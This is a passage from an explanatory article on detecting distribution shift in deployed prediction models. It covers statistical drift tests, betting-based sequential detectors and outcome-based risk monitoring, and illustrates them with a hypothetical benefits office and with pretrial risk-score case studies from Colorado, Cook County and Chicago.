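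Statistical significance doesn't make a change important, though. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among a bank's customers rises from 50 to 50.5 percent. With 100,000 customers, the KS test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15 percent, although few bankers would care. They propose a measure that doesn't depend on sample size:

Γ = Σ_j q_j × |p_j − q_j| / √(q_j(1 − q_j))

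They suggest treating a value above 0.1 as a change of practical importance. The bank's Γ is 0.01. The benefits office's is 0.13, so the change in age matters by this rule of thumb but not by the PSI's.

A general rule can't settle this because it doesn't account for what the office does with the model. Suppose the error rate is 5 percent in the youngest band, 10 percent in the middle one and 15 percent in the oldest. If those rates hold, the change in age raises the overall error rate from 10 to 11 percent, which adds 100 errors a month. The caseworkers can decide whether that calls for action.

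An alarm makes sense only when a change is too large to be due to chance and large enough to matter. The office's limit for the self-employed share is 40 percent. With an allowance of one percentage point for chance, an observed share above 41 percent is good evidence that the true share is over the limit. Ba also advises against drawing conclusions from a month without an alarm unless the test had at least an 80 percent chance of detecting the smallest change that matters.

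### Comparing all inputs together

If every applicant kept the same income but someone shuffled the rents among them, many applicants would now have a low income and a high rent, a combination that is rare in the reference data. Neither the PSI nor the KS test would detect this change, because the distribution of incomes and the distribution of rents would each stay the same.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole applications. It uses a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two cases a and b between 0 and 1, such as

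k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the cases, and σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. Then

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If nothing has changed, old applications resemble new ones as much as they resemble each other, and the MMD is close to zero. To find the threshold for significance, a program pools both samples, then repeatedly splits the cases at random into two groups and recalculates the MMD. If fewer than 5 percent of the random splits give an MMD at least as large as the original, the difference is statistically significant.

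MMD depends heavily on σ. If σ is far too large, all applications look alike, and if it is far too small, each resembles only itself. Analysts often set σ to the median distance between cases. The test compares every pair of cases, or about 200 million pairs for two samples of 10,000 applications. It also becomes less sensitive as the number of inputs per application grows.

Another option is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones:

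1. Label the reference applications "old" and the recent ones "new".
2. Train a classifier on half of each.
3. Let it guess the labels of the other half.
4. Test whether it does better than a coin toss.

If only age has changed, the best strategy is to guess "old" for everyone under 35, guess "new" for everyone aged 55 or over, and toss a coin for the rest, which is right 55 percent of the time. With 10,000 applications in the second half, chance rarely moves the accuracy more than one point from 50 percent, so 55 percent is overwhelming evidence of a change. With 50 applications, chance can easily move it by ten points, so the same result is only weak evidence.

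The classifier can also rank applications by how clearly "new" they look, and reading the top twenty may show an analyst what has changed. But the office has to remove fields such as the application date first, or the classifier will separate the samples perfectly every month.

### How the tests perform

In *Failing Loudly*, the best-known comparison, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) altered sets of images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, for example by adding noise, rotating the images or removing most of one class. They then measured how often each method detected the change, using between 10 and 10,000 images. The most successful method ran KS tests on an image classifier's class probabilities instead of on the images themselves. It detected 19 percent of the shifts with 10 images, 47 percent with 100 and 79 percent with 10,000. A classifier trained to separate old images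 from new ones detected 21 percent with 100 images and 67 percent with 10,000, because it needs enough data to learn the difference. Running many KS tests, with a stricter threshold for each, worked about as well as MMD.

At the benefits office, this would mean running one KS test on the model's risk estimates. The test ignores input changes that don't affect the estimates, which saves the analyst from investigating some irrelevant changes. The office should compare the whole distribution of estimates, because changes can cancel out in the average. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a bank where one input shifts customers towards lower risk and another shifts them towards higher risk, so the average stays the same.

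Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, looked at false alarms instead. The experiment simulated 30 days of monitoring with 14 inputs from a well-known table of adults' incomes. On every day the new cases came from the same distribution as the reference data, so every alarm was false. With an alarm level of 0.2, the PSI produced this many:

| Cases per day | Days with a false PSI alarm, out of 30 |
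|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 0 |

Ba's formula accounts for much of this. With ten groups and a large reference sample, chance alone gives an average PSI of 9 divided by the number of new cases. For 50 cases, the average is 0.18, so with 14 inputs at least one will almost always have a PSI above 0.2.

Singh then raised the ages in the data by up to 20 years over ten days. The KS test raised an alarm on up to 90 percent of the days after the change began and the classifier on up to 46 percent, while MMD with default settings detected almost nothing. This was an easy case for the KS test because only one input changed. Shuffling incomes and rents would have favoured the other two methods. The number of false KS alarms also looks too low. Fourteen separate tests at the 5 percent level should give a false alarm on about half of all days, but Singh reports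 fewer than one in 30. The results are identical with and without a correction for multiple tests, although Singh writes that the correction helped, so the software may have applied one in both cases.

### The cost of testing every week

If the office tests 15 inputs every week at the 5 percent level, it runs 780 tests a year. Even if the inputs don't change, about 39 of those tests, or 5 percent, will raise false alarms. If the inputs are independent, more than half of all weeks will have at least one false alarm. Staff who investigate three or four false alarms a month will probably stop reading the alarms.

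The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. Each input then needs a p-value below 0.0033, and the office can expect 2.6 false alarms a year instead of 39, but it will also miss more real changes.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. The analyst sorts the 15 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 1/15 of 5 percent, the next with 2/15 of 5 percent, and so on. The analyst then flags the input with the last p-value below its limit and all the inputs before it. Suppose the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.006 and 0.009. Bonferroni flags only the first input. The Benjamini-Hochberg limits are 0.0033, 0.0067 and 0.01, so that procedure flags all three. However, it limits only the expected share of false alarms among the flags, while Bonferroni limits the chance of any false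 alarm. Benjamini-Hochberg therefore suits an analyst who already suspects a change and wants to know which inputs to look at.

Both corrections need a fixed number of tests, so they can cover the 15 inputs in one week but not monitoring that continues indefinitely. The office also has to wait until the end of each week to run the tests, even if a change is obvious by Tuesday.

### Betting that something has changed

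A newer approach checks the evidence after every application. A hypothetical bettor starts with 1 euro and suspects that the self-employed share has risen from a third to a half. The bettor stakes the whole sum before each application arrives. A self-employed applicant multiplies the sum by (1/2)/(1/3) = 1.5, and a salaried one by (1/2)/(2/3) = 0.75.

If nothing has changed, the bet is fair and the bettor can't expect to gain, because 1/3 × 1.5 + 2/3 × 0.75 = 1. If the share is really a half, the bettor's wealth grows by about 6 percent per application. Large wealth is therefore evidence of a change. Statisticians call this wealth an e-value, a term for any non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 when nothing has changed. Unlike an ordinary p-value, it stays valid however often someone checks it.

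A single bettor has a weakness. During a long stable period, most of the money goes. After 1,000 ordinary applications, less than a trillionth of a euro will typically remain, and the bettor would need hundreds of applications after a real change just to recover the first euro. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure solves this by letting a new bettor join with 1 euro before every application. All of them make the same bets, so their total wealth M is easy to update:

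M_now = multiplier × (M_before + 1)

| Applicant | Multiplier | First bettor's wealth | Total wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Salaried | 0.75 | 0.56 | 1.31 |
| Self-employed | 1.5 | 0.84 | 3.47 |
| Self-employed | 1.5 | 1.27 | 6.70 |
| Salaried | 0.75 | 0.95 | 5.78 |
| Self-employed | 1.5 | 1.42 | 10.17 |
| Self-employed | 1.5 | 2.14 | 16.75 |

A related procedure, CUSUM, follows only the richest bettor instead of the total.

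The office raises an alarm when the total reaches 1/α, where α is a small number that it chooses in advance. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, give a one-line proof that the average number of applications before a false alarm, called the average run length, is at least 1/α. If nothing has changed, the expected total at the moment of the alarm can't be higher than the expected number of euros that bettors have brought in, which equals the expected number of applications. The total at that moment is at least 1/α, so the expected number of applications must be at least 1/α too.

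With 10,000 applications a month, a threshold of 120,000 gives an average of at least a year between false alarms. If the self-employed share then rises to a half, the alarm comes after fewer than 200 applications on average, which is less than a day's worth. If false alarms arrive at random and average a year apart, there is still a 63 percent chance of at least one in any given year.

An office can get a stronger guarantee by raising an alarm only when a single bettor's wealth reaches 100. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 1 percent. But *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that methods with this kind of guarantee often take longer to detect a real change. An office that can tolerate one false alarm a year is probably better off controlling the average run length.

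The office can also design its bets to ignore real but unimportant changes. The bets above are fair only if the usual share is exactly a third. At 35 percent they favour the bettor slightly, and the guarantee no longer holds. The office can instead bet against the claim that the share is 40 percent or less, its limit for the number of phone calls. Each self-employed applicant then multiplies the money by (1/2)/0.4 = 1.25, and each salaried one by (1/2)/0.6 = 0.83. The bettor can't expect to gain at any share up to 40 percent, so the guarantee holds for all of them. A rise to a half would now take up to about 600 applications to detect, or roughly two days.

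Shin and colleagues used the same idea to track the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They bet against the claim that the team loses by at least one point on average, and set the average run length to at least 1,000 games. The alarm came in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. They had to assume a limit on how large the margin could be, but needed no formula for how scores vary from game to game. According to the survey *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), e-detectors seem to be the first methods with a proven average run length for many problems of this kind.

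### Betting on unfamiliarity

The office may not know which input will change. It can then bet on the conformal p-values that it already uses to flag unfamiliar applications, which are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when nothing has changed. A bettor who suspects that applications are becoming less familiar can use the multiplier

1 + ε(p − 0.5), with ε = −1

A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the money by 1.49, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The average multiplier is 1 as long as nothing changes. With ε = 1, the bettor wins when applications are more typical than usual, and with ε = 0 there is no bet. The bettor may use past p-values to choose among these values of ε. The resulting wealth is a conformal test martingale ("martingale" is the mathematical term for wealth in a fair game). After the office has calculated an application's p-value, it adds the application to the reference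 cases. This keeps each p-value independent of the earlier ones, which the guarantee requires.

Such a monitor also reacts to harmless changes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore weights the reference cases to match the new mix. If the self-employed share rises from a third to a half, each old self-employed case counts 1.5 times and each salaried case 0.75 times. When only the mix has changed, the weighted p-values are evenly spread again and the bettor stops winning. If the bettor keeps winning, either the relation between inputs and outcome has changed or the new cases are too different for weighting to help.

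To tell these apart, Prinster and colleagues run two monitors. The main one scores how far each prediction was from the outcome, so it has to wait for outcomes. The other uses only the inputs. If both react, the cause is probably an extreme covariate shift, and if only the main one does, it is probably a concept shift. In a test on medical spending, the mix of patients changed after 500 cases without making the predictions less reliable. The ordinary martingale still raised an alarm, but the weighted one did not.

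They also introduced concept shifts into three datasets and compared their method with one that directly tracks how often predictions miss. With the chance of ever raising a false alarm held at 1 percent, the weighted martingale needed 116 to 190 cases on average to detect the shift, and the other method needed 537 to 803. When both methods controlled only the average run length, the advantage was much smaller, and on the bicycle rental data it disappeared (156 cases against 154). A later version of the paper corrects the theory by adding a condition that the p-values must meet to be independent. This condition holds for the kind of shift in these experiments but not for every shift.

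A bettor can invent new bets during monitoring, as long as each one is set before the next case arrives. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that repeatedly estimates when the stream changed, trains a classifier to separate the cases before and after that point, and uses the classifier's scores as the next bet. In a stream of bird photographs where the share of birds with white crowns rose from 30 to 95 percent, monitors that learned this way detected the change much faster than those with a fixed measure. Zhou and colleagues also applied the method to text. Their proof covers only very large reference samples, but in their experiments 30 reference cases were enough to keep false alarms as rare as intended.

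### Alarms without harm and harm without alarms

Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects from one range of angles and tested it on photographs from the opposite side. Their tests correctly reported a change, but the classifier was as accurate as before. They even found a significant difference between the standard training and test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. Researchers had for years treated the two sets as coming from the same distribution, without noticeable harm.

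An alarm can also come from a change in the records when the customers themselves haven't changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit model that treats customers with several recent credit enquiries as high-risk. In their example, a new lender enters the market and looks up everyone's credit record for an advertising campaign, which adds an enquiry to each record. Every customer now seems riskier, though none has become more likely to default. A test on the inputs would react the same way to a real influx of risky customers, so an analyst has to find out which has happened before deciding what to do.

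The opposite failure, in which these tests miss a harmful change, is more dangerous. After the rule change that made salaried applicants the error-prone group, the PSI would be close to zero for every input, a classifier couldn't tell old applications from new ones, and bets based only on the inputs wouldn't make money. Dolin and colleagues point out that tests for covariate shift assume a stable relation between inputs and outcome, which in practice is usually impossible to verify without a separate test. To run that test, the office needs applications that caseworkers have checked.

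## Tracking whether predictions still come true

Outcome monitoring compares a model's predictions with what later happened. Suppose caseworkers at the benefits office fully check 100 randomly chosen applications every month, about 67 from salaried applicants and 33 from self-employed ones. The rule change that made salaried applicants the error-prone group did not alter the inputs. But with one month of full checks, a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would have a roughly 75 to 80 percent chance of detecting the change in each group.

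Few public-sector models are this easy to monitor. A probation service may wait two years for an outcome, and a court never learns how the people it jailed would have behaved if released. A decision based on a prediction can also change whether the prediction comes true.

### Late, selective and altered outcomes

The wait for an answer consists of the time it takes to collect enough cases and the time it takes for each case to have an outcome. If p₀ is the expected rate and p₁ is the higher rate that the organisation wants to detect, the number of outcomes it needs is about

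n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. Detecting a rise from 20 to 25 percent takes about 420 outcomes, while a rise to 30 percent takes 110 and a rise to 22 percent takes about 2,500.

A county court that releases 35 people a month would need a year to collect 420 cases. If each case needs two years of follow-up, the court would have its result after three years, and by then the tool may have changed again. The Dutch probation service makes 43,500 OxRec assessments a year, so it collects 420 cases in under four days. Nearly all of its wait is follow-up, which more cases can't shorten. The service could count reoffending after six months instead, but it would then need a six-month rate from the reference data for comparison, and it would miss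 any change that only appears later.

An organisation that waits for outcomes can still be misled if it sees them for only some cases. Moore, Ferguson and Guerin (2023) point out in *How accurate are rebuttable presumptions of pretrial dangerousness?* that a bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it grants the loan, and a court learns how a defendant behaves before trial only if a judge releases them. Suppose a tool correctly gives 100 defendants a 30 percent risk of committing a new crime if released. The judge has more information than the tool and jails 50 of them, including 20 of the 30 who would have committed one. Of the 50 who go free, 10 commit a crime, or 20 percent. The tool now seems to overestimate risk by half, although its estimate was right. Without assumptions about the people in jail, the outcomes show only that the true rate for all 100 lies between 10 and 60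 percent.

The benefits office has the same problem because caseworkers phone only applicants with high scores. It can solve this by fully checking a random sample of the applications below the threshold. If caseworkers check 1 in 100 of them, each error they find represents about 100. A court can't jail or release people at random to get better statistics, but it can at least publish how many people in each risk category its judges released.

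Decisions can also alter the outcome itself. If a tool predicts that 40 percent of a group will reoffend, but only 25 percent do so under close supervision by probation workers, either the tool overestimated the risk or the supervision worked. Other decisions can make reoffending more likely. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *What Do Criminal Justice Risk Assessments Actually Assess?* describes research in which adolescents had more antisocial attitudes, behaviours and friends after each arrest or conviction. A score that leads to more arrests could therefore contribute to the reoffending it predicts.

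The benefits office can avoid much of this by having caseworkers record each error before they correct it. A probation service can't do the same, because when supervision prevents someone from reoffending, there is no offence to record. It can only store what it did in each case alongside the prediction, so that an analyst can later compare people who had similar scores but were treated differently.

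### A running bound on the model's error

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a monitor that raises an alarm only when a model has become worse by more than a chosen amount. It needs a loss, which is a number for how wrong each prediction was. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, so that the average loss is the error rate. The monitor works like this:

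1. Calculate the average loss on reference cases that the developers held back from training, and add a margin for chance. This gives an upper bound U.
2. After each new outcome, calculate the average loss since launch and subtract a margin. This gives a lower bound L.
3. Raise an alarm when L > U + ε, where ε is the increase that the organisation will tolerate.

If each bound has at most a 2.5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 percent. This holds however often someone checks, because the margin in the second step is valid at all times simultaneously. That margin comes from the same kind of mathematics as testing by betting. Ordinary confidence bounds lack this property. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, one that was supposed to fail 10 percent of the time soon failed more often than that when they recalculated it after every case.

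The guarantee requires independent cases, correct outcomes and a loss with a fixed maximum. It requires no assumption about the kind of shift. Outcomes may arrive late, and the data may keep changing during monitoring.

The guarantee makes the monitor conservative. In one experiment, a reference sample of 1,000 cases needed a margin of about 2.5 percentage points, and the tolerated increase in error, ε, was 5 points. With an original error rate of 20 percent, the monitor would not raise an alarm until there was enough evidence that the average error rate was above 27.5 percent. An increase to 27 percent would exceed the tolerated amount, but the monitor would probably never report it. A larger reference sample reduces the margin.

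Averaging over the whole time since launch also slows detection. Suppose a model has an error rate of 20 percent for its first 1,000 cases and 35 percent after that. The average since launch doesn't reach 27.5 percent until another 1,000 outcomes have arrived, and the lower bound takes even longer. To reduce this delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test with every case and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. The organisation then controls the average run length instead of the chance of ever having a false alarm. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, propose a related method whose expected delay is shorter when the loss increases more.

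Podkopaev and Ramdas tested their monitor on a network that reads handwritten digits. They blurred some images, drew zigzags over others and moved the digit within the frame in others. All of these changes are visible, so a sensitive test on the inputs would probably report every one. Moving the digit was the only change that consistently made the network perform much worse, although to a person it looks like the least harmful. The monitor raised an alarm for it.

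The choice of loss matters as much as the mathematics. Podkopaev and Ramdas also use the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0). At the benefits office, it gives a misleading result:

| | Brier score | Actual minus estimated rate, salaried | Actual minus estimated rate, self-employed |
|---|---|---|---|
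| Reference data | 0.085 | 0 | 0 |
| Covariate shift | 0.104 | 0 | 0 |
| Base-rate shift | 0.156 | +5.6 points | +16 points |
| Concept shift | 0.100 | +7.5 points | −15 points |

The Brier score is worse after the covariate shift, when every estimate is still right, than after the concept shift, when the caseworkers phone the wrong people. The covariate shift raises the score because self-employed applicants are harder to predict and there are now more of them. The difference between actual and estimated rates isn't affected by how hard applicants are to predict, but the office has to calculate it for each group because the concept shift leaves it at exactly zero across all applicants.

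### Adding labels from another model

Real outcomes are often expensive because a person has to establish each one. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, therefore combine a few of them with many guesses from a second model. The estimated loss is

average loss on unchecked cases, using guesses + (average real loss on checked cases − average loss on checked cases, using guesses)

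Suppose a language model reads 1,500 unchecked applications at the benefits office and guesses which contain errors. If the guesses are right, the office's model is wrong on 18 percent of the applications. Caseworkers fully check another 100 and find that the office's model is wrong on 22, while the language model's guesses would have put the number at 15. The guesses understate the error rate by 7 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 18 + 7 = 25 percent.

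The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the second model guesses badly. A good second model makes the estimate more precise, because the difference between real and guessed losses then varies little. Zhang and colleagues also use past data to decide how much weight to give the guesses. They then apply the same kind of running bound as Podkopaev and Ramdas, with the same guarantee against false alarms.

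In the experiments, each time step brought one case with a real outcome and 15 without. One experiment gradually added noise to photographs until an image classifier's average error passed the tolerated level at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method that used only real outcomes did so at about step 800. Another experiment gave a small language model increasingly hard questions, and the model's error passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the outcomes-only method did so at about step 530. When GPT-4.1 supplied the guesses and the combined method adjusted their weight, the alarm came at step 450, which cut the delay by about a third compared with using only real outcomes.

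These are useful savings, but Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25 percent chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen all the delays. False alarms in the language-model test stayed below the rate they had set.

The method also needs real outcomes from a random sample of current cases. A benefits office can get them by checking applications. For OxRec, the newest complete outcomes are for people whom probation workers assessed two years ago. If the second model's guesses have become worse since then, the organisation can't use those outcomes to correct them. Prediction-powered monitoring reduces the number of outcomes an organisation needs but doesn't make them arrive sooner.

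### Watching plausible models disagree

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, try to do without outcomes altogether. Many different models can fit the same training data about equally well. They agree on familiar cases, where the data leave little room for disagreement, and may disagree on unfamiliar ones. Their method, D3M, uses more disagreement as a sign that the deployed model is getting worse:

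1. Train a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible outputs instead of a single one. Sampling from this range gives many slightly different versions of the model.
2. Take a batch of familiar cases that were not in the training data. Count how often each version disagrees with the main prediction and record the highest rate. Repeat this for many batches.
3. Do the same for a batch of new cases. Raise an alarm if the highest rate of disagreement is among the top 10 percent of those recorded before launch.

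Once the model is in use, D3M needs no training data, which helps hospitals that may not keep patients' records on every device. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on three changes known to make models worse. The table shows how often it raised an alarm:

| New cases | Batch of 10 | Batch of 20 | Batch of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| A newly collected set of everyday photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
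| Tissue images from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

Fifty cases is far fewer than the 420 outcomes above, and D3M doesn't need to wait for their outcomes. But its results for heart patients varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs with batches of 50. At that batch size, an older method, Detectron, did better on the heart patients and photographs (82 and 83 percent), though it needs the training data and has to fine-tune models during monitoring.

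Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then ran it on records from later six-month periods. Its accuracy barely changed, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, accuracy fell and D3M detected the change, though a rule that checked patients' ages would also have caught it.

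### Why some changes require outcomes

Imagine two versions of the benefits office. In one, the rules stay the same. In the other, the new rules make salaried applicants the error-prone group, but the applications look exactly as they did before. A monitor that only receives applications gets the same data in both, so its chance of raising an alarm must also be the same:

P(alarm | rules changed) = P(alarm | rules unchanged)

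If the monitor raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time, it detects the rule change 5 percent of the time. This is true of D3M, any out-of-distribution score and a language model that reads every form, however much data or computing power they have. The methods of Podkopaev and Ramdas and of Zhang and colleagues can detect such a change because they use real outcomes, though Zhang and colleagues have only a few.

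Nguyen and colleagues prove that more disagreement means worse predictions, but they acknowledge that the proof assumes the correct answer for each input stays the same. They also prove that D3M can fail even when this assumption holds. If the plausible models can disagree as much on familiar cases as on new ones, D3M detects a harmful shift about as rarely as it raises false alarms, however many cases it is given. This failure is more likely when the deployed model was inaccurate to begin with.

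Some concept shifts also change the inputs, so a monitor without outcome data may detect them. Other information can also help, such as the version of the benefits office's rulebook. But society can change without any such record of the change, and American pretrial risk scores are an example of what can happen then.

### "Zombie predictions" in bail courts

When American judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial, many courts give them a score for the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. Koepke and Robinson (2018), in *Danger Ahead*, argue that these scores are often "zombie predictions", because developers based them on data from older bail systems. States have often introduced the scores together with reforms that reduce those risks, so the scores will tend to be too high.

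Court reminders are a simple example. Koepke and Robinson cite an experiment in New York City in which informative text messages reduced missed court dates by 26 percent. If a group of defendants used to miss court 40 percent of the time, such messages would lower the rate to about 30 percent, but a tool fitted to the old data would still predict 40 percent.

Releasing more people can also make those people less risky. In a study of Harris County, Texas, that Koepke and Robinson cite, jail before trial made defendants more than 30 percent more likely to face new felony charges within a year. Old data include many people who spent days or weeks in jail before they could pay for their release. Someone who goes home immediately may keep a job that those people lost.

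The best evidence in *Danger Ahead* comes from Colorado, where developers released a revised risk tool in October 2012. A sweeping bail reform became law in May 2013. The tool puts defendants in four categories, with 4 the riskiest:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Missed court** | | | | |
| Projected | 5% | 15% | 23% | 49% |
| Denver, 2013 | 7% | 11% | 16% | 20% |
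| Denver, 2014 | 5% | 14% | 16% | 23% |
| Mesa, 2014 | 7% | 9% | 13% | 15% |
| **New offence** | | | | |
| Projected | 9% | 20% | 31% | 42% |
| Denver, 2013 | 3% | 8% | 15% | 18% |
| Denver, 2014 | 4% | 7% | 14% | 20% |
| Mesa, 2014 | 11% | 21% | 25% | 28% |

The tool clearly overestimated the risk of people in category 4, but it is less clear that reform was the reason. If the 2013 law had caused the gap between predicted and actual risk, the gap should have grown in 2014, the first full year under the law. In Denver, it shrank slightly.

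The pattern across categories can also help explain why outcomes differed from projections. New offences in Denver were less than half the projected rate in every category, which is consistent with a general fall in risk or a narrower definition of an offence. Missed court dates, and new offences in Mesa, were close to or above the projection in category 1 and far below it in category 4. A tool fitted too closely to its developers' sample can produce this second pattern without any reform, because it exaggerates the differences between people.

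Koepke and Robinson found a smaller gap for the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used tool based on nearly 750,000 cases. In places that tested it, people in the highest category missed court 30 percent of the time instead of the projected 40. For new crimes, the rate was 52 percent instead of the projected 55. Reminders affect missed court dates more directly than crime, so the larger difference for missed court dates is consistent with their argument but doesn't prove it.

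An overestimate can also lead to a decision that keeps the error from being corrected. If a judge jails someone because of a high score, that person never gets the chance to show that the score was wrong.

### Cook County's violence flag

Cook County, which includes Chicago, adopted the PSA in 2015. The PSA scores people's risk of missing court dates and committing new crimes, and flags those at high risk of committing a new violent crime. The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* analysed court data on people released between October 2017 and December 2018. Fewer than 1 percent of those with the violence flag were charged with a new violent crime during their release, which according to The Appeal is less than a tenth of the rate in the training documents.

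The size of that gap is uncertain. The Appeal also reports that 7 percent of people with the highest violence score in the PSA's original data had a new arrest for violence. If Cook County's rate was just under 1 percent, that figure makes the gap closer to sevenfold.

Violent crime before trial is rare, so even a good flag will mostly pick out people who don't commit it. The finding that 99 percent of "high risk" defendants don't reoffend violently is therefore weaker evidence against the flag than it seems. According to an advocate quoted by The Appeal, the rate of violent reoffending was 1 percent with the flag and half a percent without it, so the flag may still have ranked people correctly. The problem is calibration, because a judge who sees a violence flag is unlikely to assume the risk is as low as 1 percent.

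Detention is one rival explanation for the gap between 1 and 7 percent. More than half of the "high risk" defendants in Cook County stayed in jail until their cases ended, and judges may have kept the most dangerous ones there. Suppose judges released exactly half of the flagged defendants, and 1 percent of those released committed a violent crime. If 13 percent of the jailed half would have committed one if released, the rate for the whole group would be 7 percent. A 13 percent rate is quite possible, so detention alone could explain the gap.

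Judges jailing the riskiest defendants is a much weaker explanation for the gap in new crimes of any kind. Of the released people with the highest score, 24 percent faced new charges in Cook County, compared with a rearrest rate of 55 percent in the original data. If half of the Cook County group stayed in jail, 86 percent of those jailed would have had to commit a crime if released to bring the overall rate up to 55 percent. Judges would need to be remarkably good at recognising who would reoffend. The original 55 percent also covers only released people, so if judges in the original data had jailed the riskiest defendants too, the true gap would be even larger.

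Different definitions could explain some of the rest. Cook County counted charges while the original data counted arrests, and prosecutors don't charge everyone the police arrest. The PSA's definition of violence leaves out gun possession, so a court that included it would get a higher rate. The length of follow-up also matters. The Appeal doesn't report whether the court waited for each case to close. If it didn't, someone released in December 2018 had only a few weeks to commit a crime before the data ended.

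Results from other places that use the PSA vary widely. The Appeal gives figures for Kentucky and New Jersey. Moore and colleagues studied more than 15,000 felony defendants released over four years in the New Mexico county that includes Albuquerque:

| Place | Group | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook County | violence flag | charge for a violent crime | under 1% |
| Kentucky | violence flag | arrest for a violent crime | 3% |
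| New Mexico | highest score and violence flag | charge for a violent felony | 7% |
| New Jersey | highest risk category | arrest for a violent crime | 14% |

A spokesman for the New Jersey courts suggested that release rates may explain some of the differences. New Jersey releases 96 percent of defendants, so its judges see outcomes for nearly everyone. But Cook County releases 84 percent and Kentucky 69 percent, so if overall release rates were the main reason, Cook County should have a higher rate of violence than Kentucky. The release rate among flagged defendants would be more informative.

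In New Mexico, 29 percent of the people with the highest score and the flag were charged with a new crime of any kind, which is close to Cook County's 24 percent and far from 55 percent. This makes it more plausible that general crime was overestimated in both places. The violence flag's record in Cook County is still hard to interpret.

Cook County's judges already received quarterly reports on new crimes among the people they had released, including their PSA scores. But the PSA was designed to be the same everywhere, so it didn't change in response to these outcomes. Matthew DeMichele, who led the Kentucky study, told The Appeal that courts could improve accuracy by regularly recalibrating scores to local conditions, although many don't collect the data they would need.

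### The Chicago birth cohorts

*Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem of missing outcomes for people in jail. It uses data on 1,057 people from a representative sample of Chicago's neighbourhoods. Researchers first visited their families in the mid-1990s, when the children were newborn, 9, 12 or 15 years old. The newborns form the younger cohort, and the other three groups, born between 1979 and 1988, form the older one. Illinois arrest records covered everyone up to 2020.

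Montana and colleagues fitted models to the older cohort to predict whether someone would have an arrest between the ages of 17 and 24. One model used well-known risk factors such as sex, race, self-control and family poverty. Another could choose from 35 inputs, including facts about the neighbourhood. Both were well calibrated for the older cohort. Montana and colleagues then applied them to the younger cohort:

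| | Well-known risk factors | 35 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, older cohort | 0.726 | 0.730 |
| AUC, younger cohort | 0.669 | 0.712 |
| Overestimate of arrests, younger cohort | 89% | 56% |

The larger model's AUC barely fell, so an agency that monitored only ranking would have seen little reason to worry, even though the model predicted about three arrests for every two that occurred.

The overestimate appeared among Black participants, Latino participants, and white and other participants. In models that used the well-known risk factors, it ranged from 67 to 122 percent. Adding an arrest at 17 or 18 as an input reduced the overestimate but did not remove it. The overestimate also remained among people with very low self-control, so the models were not wrong only about people at low risk.

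Recalibrating the models with one common factor would not have fully repaired them, because the relationship between some inputs and arrest had changed, a problem known as concept shift. Having a parent or other caregiver who had immigrated to the United States was associated with a lower risk of arrest in the older cohort but a higher risk in the younger one. Other inputs, such as self-control, kept the same relationship to arrest.

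The evidence that ranking changed is weaker. Montana and colleagues fitted new models to the younger cohort, and on average only 53 percent of the people the new models placed in the highest-risk quarter were also in the older models' highest-risk quarter. They attribute this to social change because different types of model fitted to the older cohort agreed much more with each other. But those models shared training data, and models fitted to separate samples of a few hundred people can rank people differently by chance even if society has not changed.

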